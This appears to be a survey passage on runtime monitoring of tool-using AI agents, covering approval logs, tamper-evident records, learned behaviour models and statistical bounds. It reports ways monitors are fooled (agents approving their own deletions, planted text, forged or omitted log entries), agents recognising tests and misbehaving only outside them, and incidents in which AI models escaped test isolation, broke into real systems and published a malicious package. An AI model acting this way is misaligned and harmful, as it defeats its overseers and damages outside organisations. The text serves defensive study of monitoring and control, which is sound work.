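A monitor cannot assume that forbidden runs won't occur if the agent can override the checker that blocks them. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested software that blocks a forbidden call with a warning but allows it if the agent repeats it unchanged. Compliance improved for five of seven language models, but every forbidden run remained possible.

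### Approvals and who records them

A rule about approvals is useful only if the approvals reach the monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used MonPoly, the monitor for ordered messages mentioned earlier, to apply five rules of this kind to existing collections of recorded agent runs. One rule prohibited destructive actions without an earlier approval.

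| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| attacks in the STAC collection | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| successful attacks in the AgentDojo collection | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the rule "no risky action without approval" forbade every risky action. In the banking tasks, where almost everything involves moving money, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore attribute the false alarms to the records rather than the logic.

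A recorded approval can also come from the agent itself. In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The monitor reports nothing because it counts the agent's own call as an approval. Attackers can also exploit the record by planting text. Kekatos and colleagues also tested rules about where a value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. An attacker who planted one line of text could defeat a simple version of this check on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the value only from the lookup that produced it stopped this attack.

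The record of an agent's actions usually comes from the harness alone. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, did not record tool calls that it had refused, often because the model had sent several at once. It did not record the refusals either. These omissions would not affect a count of completed deletions, but they would make a count of attempted deletions wrong.

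The agent may also be able to change the record. The transcripts examined in *Ring-0 by Default* are stored in files that the agent's own tools can modify. When a user resumed a session, all three command-line agents tested there loaded a forged entry as if the user had written it. Such an entry could be an approval.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. A common technique is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so later changes can be detected. But a hash chain protects entries only after the harness has written them. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply from its record in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and the hash chain appeared valid in all 28.

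Zhao proves that no log can establish that every action complied if only the agent and its operators write it, and they may omit actions but never invent them. For any log consistent with full compliance, the agent could have taken one more action that broke the rules and left it out, producing the same log. In the terms used earlier, C(r) contains a violating run for every record r. Signatures and hash chains do not change this.

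A single forbidden action can still disprove compliance, much as a monitor's verdict of "violated" can be trustworthy when events may be lost. But showing that an action had no approval requires a complete log of approvals. Zhao gives the example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each attachment and recipient in advance. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation and the mail server recorded the delivery, but the approval server's complete log contained no approval. That email is enough to disprove the claim that the agent always followed the policy.

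The remedy is a second record that the agent and its harness don't write. Dai and colleagues kept one at the points where the harness exchanges messages with the model and acts on its environment. By comparing the two records, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. For the file-clearing agent, the file system could log deletions and the approval service could log approvals. If both logs are complete and their clocks agree, the monitor can determine whether the agent followed the permission rule without relying on the agent's account.

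Even an independent recorder captures only what passes through the point where it is installed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that its recorder misses any action that bypasses the gateway. The paper suggests running the gateway on protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but flaws in the protection could still allow one.

### Test environments that were not isolated

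In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which an isolation assumption was false. In each, a cybersecurity exercise required a Claude model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter a security company's database.

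The model got past PyPI's registration checks. It needed an email address to register and first tried to get one by paying for a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

If the environments had been isolated, no run could have harmed an outside organization. As with the gateway, the assumption implied the requirement, so a monitor that assumed isolation would have had nothing to check while the attacks took place.

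The incidents came to light only when Anthropic searched old transcripts. An initial scan of about 141,000 found three incidents but missed one from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. This wider search found no other case as severe. It was in effect a late check for records that did not fit the assumption. A public address in a transcript isn't conclusive, because an exercise can simulate one. A firewall log or a test connection made from inside the environment before the run would have been better evidence.

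Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not, so its own account was poor evidence of its situation. Anthropic later found that monitors reading such reasoning after a run would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to the same false conclusion. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught the behavior.

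The four environments' guarantees were also not independent, because the same outside partner had built them all. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents, but also that a model should behave well when other protections fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which there was no isolation to rely on, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

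An agent can also make an assumption false during a run, even if the settings were correct at the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that they exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A test connection before the run could have revealed Anthropic's misconfiguration, but only a check that continued during the run could have detected the breakout by OpenAI's models.

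## Assumptions learned from an AI agent's past behaviour

Tools, permissions and gateways limit what an agent can do, but they don't determine what it will do within those limits. Suppose the file-clearing agent can call *ask* and *delete* in any order, but in 3,000 recorded runs it has always waited for an *approve* before its first *delete*. An engineer might assume that it always will. Only the recorded runs support this assumption, and its quality depends on how the engineer builds a model from them.

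### Learning by asking

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the system can produce a given sequence of events. L* builds an automaton from the results, treating two prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that the system can produce after one but not the other. An equivalence query then checks whether the automaton allows exactly the system's runs. If it doesn't, the query returns a sequence on which the two differ, which L* uses to correct the automaton.

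L* ends with an exact model if every answer is right, but nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box. A program might ask permission for its first 50 deletions and then stop, and no test with 50 deletions or fewer would distinguish it from one that always asks. In practice, engineers replace the equivalence query with a large batch of tests. If they know a limit on the program's number of states, a finite batch can be conclusive, though it may have to be enormous. Otherwise, random tests show only that the model is probably right about most sequences of the kind tested.

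Even membership queries are difficult with language models, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. An agent that does not delete a file in one run may delete it in the next.

When the task is small, an agent's behaviour can be learned by asking it what it would do in each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this using a complete model of the environment, and records the action the language model chooses in every reachable state. A model checker can then analyse the agent and its environment together exactly. The method requires an agent that has no memory and always makes the same choice in the same state, and an environment small enough to enumerate. None of these conditions holds for an agent that works through a long conversation on a real file system.

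### Learning from logs

Most work on agents fits a model to logs. A log records only what the agent has done, so it cannot show what the agent is unable to do. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) points out that such positive examples alone have been known since 1967 to be insufficient for identifying a system's full set of runs. Any log fits both an automaton that allows everything and one that allows only the logged runs.

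As a simple compromise, Cho and colleagues use an automaton with one state for each kind of event, plus a starting state. It allows event b after event a if b came directly after a somewhere in the log. On twelve public datasets, the automata had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of a new run on average.

An automaton of this kind can allow too many runs or too few. Suppose the log contains the runs *ask*, *approve*, *other*, *delete* and *ask*, *other*, *other*. The automaton then also allows *ask*, *other*, *delete*, in which the agent deletes a file after a refusal, because each pair of neighboring events occurs somewhere in the log. Such extra runs only delay the verdicts of a predictive monitor, but a monitor that looks for unusual behavior will miss any that matches them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial run made up of ordinary pairs can pass as normal.

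Missing runs are worse because they can make a predictive verdict false. Cho and colleagues drop any transition that the log contains only once, unless it is the only way to continue from its state. Suppose one of 3,000 logged runs contains a *delete* directly after an *ask*, while every other *delete* directly follows an *approve*. The automaton omits the exception, so before the first event, a monitor that relies on the automaton reports that the permission rule is satisfied, although the log contains a violation.

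Keeping every transition helps only with those that the log contains. Suppose there are r transitions, each of which appears in a run with probability at least p. N independent runs miss a given transition with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of missing any of them is at most r(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

Cho and colleagues calculate that 693 runs are enough for the 51 transitions of the SWE-agent programming harness if p is 1% and δ is 5%. The same formula requires about 69,000 runs if the rarest transition appears in one run in 10,000. It is impossible to tell from the log how rare any missing transitions are, and therefore to confirm from the log alone that it contains enough runs.

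### Fitting probabilities

A Markov chain adds a probability to each transition, which the engineer estimates by counting. If the agent's log contains 200 *ask* events, 190 followed directly by *approve* and 10 by *other*, the engineer estimates the probability of the next event after an *ask* as 95% for *approve*, 5% for *other* and zero for *delete*.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) treats unobserved transitions as absent by design. This makes sense for detecting anomalies, since a new transition deserves attention, but it is unsafe for prediction.

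A common remedy is to add 1 to each count. With three possible continuations, the estimate for *delete* becomes 1/203, or about 0.5%. This figure comes from the formula, not from anything the agent did, so the true probability could be far lower or several times higher. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) smooths its estimates this way, but only for transitions that an expert considers possible.

A Markov chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. Whether this is reasonable depends on what counts as a state. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort an agent's commands and their results into categories. The Alergia algorithm then merges two histories into one state only if similar events tend to follow them, so a state can retain part of the past. They learned each chain from 20 runs of an agent that breaks into deliberately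 vulnerable machines, so an outcome that occurs in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of never appearing in the data.

An engineer can test the assumption about memory, but some tests can miss that it is false. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) simulated 15 sets of runs in which the next step depended on the last two. A test that compared only how long runs took to succeed accepted the simple chain for all 15 sets, while a test that compared the chain with a two-step model rejected it for all 15. The method has not yet been validated on raw logs from real agents.

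If the states are adequate and there are enough runs, the estimated risk is probably close to the true risk. Wang and Wei calculate that estimating a household agent's risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. They used 30 runs per task. Even with enough runs, the true risk could be 10% when the estimate is zero.

### Monitors that predict an agent's failures

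Wang and Wei's system, first released as *Pro2Guard* (2025), describes each situation by a few yes-or-no conditions that experts choose, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Before each action, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. They tested it on a simulated household agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini.

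| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent and let it reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, reducing their rate by 38 points, but it also lowered the completion rate by 49 points. Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, though they work only if the agent heeds them.

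Wang and Wei measured lead time and false alarms only on Apollo, driving software that uses no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning in seven scenarios, with less than a second in three of them. The longest warning they report, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate was 100%.

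*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its model of the agent's behaviour while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from the chance results of its actions. Koohestani applied it to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs, using hand-written states such as "try to fix the bug". The paper shows that the approach runs but gives no figures for accuracy, false alarms or lead time.

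TriCEGAR, the later system by Koohestani and colleagues, learns its states instead of using hand-written ones. It builds a decision tree from the yes-or-no questions that best predict the next tool call, such as whether the agent has written any files. In a test on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal synthetic runs, it detected runs of unusual length and runs with unusual proportions of reading and writing, but the check on proportions raised many false alarms. Koohestani and colleagues attribute these to states that group different behavior together, and they have not yet built the step that would split those states.

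*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, using runs from 17 agents and 39 language models on four benchmarks that cover web browsing, customer service, command-line work and tasks that test specialized skills. A small neural network learned to predict failure from finished runs labeled only as successes or failures. With its alert threshold set to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, the network caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. In one failed customer-service run of 20 steps, it first raised an alert at step 13.

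When failures are rare, most alarms from a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate will be false. If one run in 100 fails and the monitor catches 93% of failures, it will raise more than ten false alarms for every true one.

When failures are common, a monitor can score well without learning much. Cho and colleagues' monitor flagged failing SWE-agent runs after about a third of the run. It caught 96% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. But 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored slightly better on their combined measure of these two rates.

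Huang and colleagues also turned their network's event categories into automata with an average of 5 to 32 states, depending on the setting. The automata kept about 91% of the network's accuracy in ranking risky runs. The researchers used one automaton to search customer-service runs for violations of five rules about tool use. Because the automaton can join pieces of different runs into one that never happened, they checked each suspected violation against the original record. They confirmed violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, so predicting task failure is not the same as predicting a broken rule.

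### What 3,000 clean runs prove

An engineer can bound how often the agent breaks an assumption without using the model. If each run has probability p of a breach, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.001, and less for any higher p. If no breach is seen in those runs, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. In general, n runs without a breach give a bound of roughly 3/n.

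At that rate, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are also clean is the cube root of 0.05, or about 37%. The clean record is therefore consistent with about a 63% chance of at least one breach in those runs.

| Runs with no breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Chance of a breach in 1,000 more runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
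| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a monitor can safely treat the assumption as certain only if the rate is zero, and no number of clean runs can establish that.

The calculation also requires independent runs and a record that would have revealed every breach. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks, each repeated 100 times. If some tasks always cause a breach and others never do, the repetitions add no information, and the bound on the share of dangerous tasks is 9.5%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that shared conditions of this kind make an unbroken series of successes more likely than if the runs were independent. The paper suggests comparing the two probabilities to test for hidden dependence.

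Dependence between errors also matters when safeguards are combined. Two checks that each miss 1% of violations would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, but 1% if they missed the same ones. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however such errors are related. Calculating these bounds still requires an error rate for each check, which has to be obtained separately.

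### When the model, the prompts or the tasks change

The bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to further runs drawn in the same way as the first 3,000. If the language model, the prompt or the mix of tasks changes, the bound no longer applies, and the earlier runs don't count towards a new one.

Some learned structure may still apply when the language model changes. In three sets of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues found that an automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow every run of each one. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the order of events more than the language model does. Their failure predictors transferred less well, with an average score of 0.88 on the language model that supplied the training runs and 0.79 on the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Huang and colleagues have not measured how their monitor performs on unseen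 tasks or agents.

Engineers of self-driving cars and aircraft deal with this problem by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A monitor can then check whether those conditions still hold. In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022), Hazem Torfah and colleagues proposed learning such monitors. Their monitor uses quantities observable at runtime to predict whether a black-box system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. Torfah and Sanjit Seshia published a follow-up on black-box machine-learning models later that year. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, cites both papers. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) attempts to derive the conditions from data.

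*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Its operating conditions include institutional rules as well as physical limits, so a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor may be barred from it at certain hours. Every guarantee that depends on these conditions is void when they are not met. For the file-clearing agent, a monitor can easily check that the language model, the prompt and the tools are the ones that produced the 3,000 runs. Checking that today's request resembles the earlier ones is much harder, and a learned test of resemblance would need its own evidence that it works.

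### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

For some systems, an engineer can calculate what a learned component *must* do instead of estimating what it does. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studied an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and an ordinary controller steers by these estimates. The network is too complex to verify, so they analyze everything else:

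1. Combine models of the controller and the aircraft's movement, and mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway as an error.
2. Work backward, and also mark each state from which the aircraft can reach an error before another estimate could prevent it.
3. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state.

The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the taxiway if and only if the network produces only these sequences. A weakest assumption exists here because the assumption has to guarantee a safety requirement, not just make one monitorable.

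At runtime, the monitor receives the estimates but not the aircraft's true position, so it must forbid a sequence of estimates if any position compatible with that sequence could lead to an error. This makes the assumption stricter.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use samples of the network's output only to estimate how often it will break the assumption. If this estimate is too low, the monitor will interrupt the aircraft more often than expected, but it will not wrongly declare a dangerous sequence safe. That guarantee depends on the models of the controller and the aircraft, and on a safe way to respond when the network breaks the assumption. A gateway for tool calls has the same advantage because its limits come from the requirement, not from the agent's past behaviour.

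### Relearning, and behavior that samples miss

The best argument for learned assumptions is that engineers can check and update them. If every event is visible, the monitor gives an out-of-model verdict at the first event that does not fit the learned automaton. Cho and colleagues' automata take at most 110 milliseconds to build, so an engineer could rebuild one every day. Learned automata can also describe habits that no designer wrote down, which helps engineers find out what normal behavior looks like.

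Relearning can also hide a problem. If the agent starts to delete files without approval and the new log includes those runs, the next automaton will accept them as normal behaviour, so someone has to examine each departure from the current automaton before it enters the training data. An out-of-model verdict may also come too late, since the event that disproves the assumption may be the deletion itself.

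Strategic behavior can be even harder to sample than rare behavior, and may be impossible to sample. Suppose the agent deletes files without permission only when the owner's calendar shows that the owner is away, and no test includes such a calendar. The breach rate in tests is zero, and three million clean tests would reveal no more than 3,000. An agent that can recognize a test could deliberately misbehave only outside tests. An attacker could cause the same pattern by searching for the one document that makes the agent misbehave, rather than choosing documents at random.

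An engineer can still use a learned model to give early warnings and flag unusual runs, as long as an ordinary monitor checks the permission rule without using that model.
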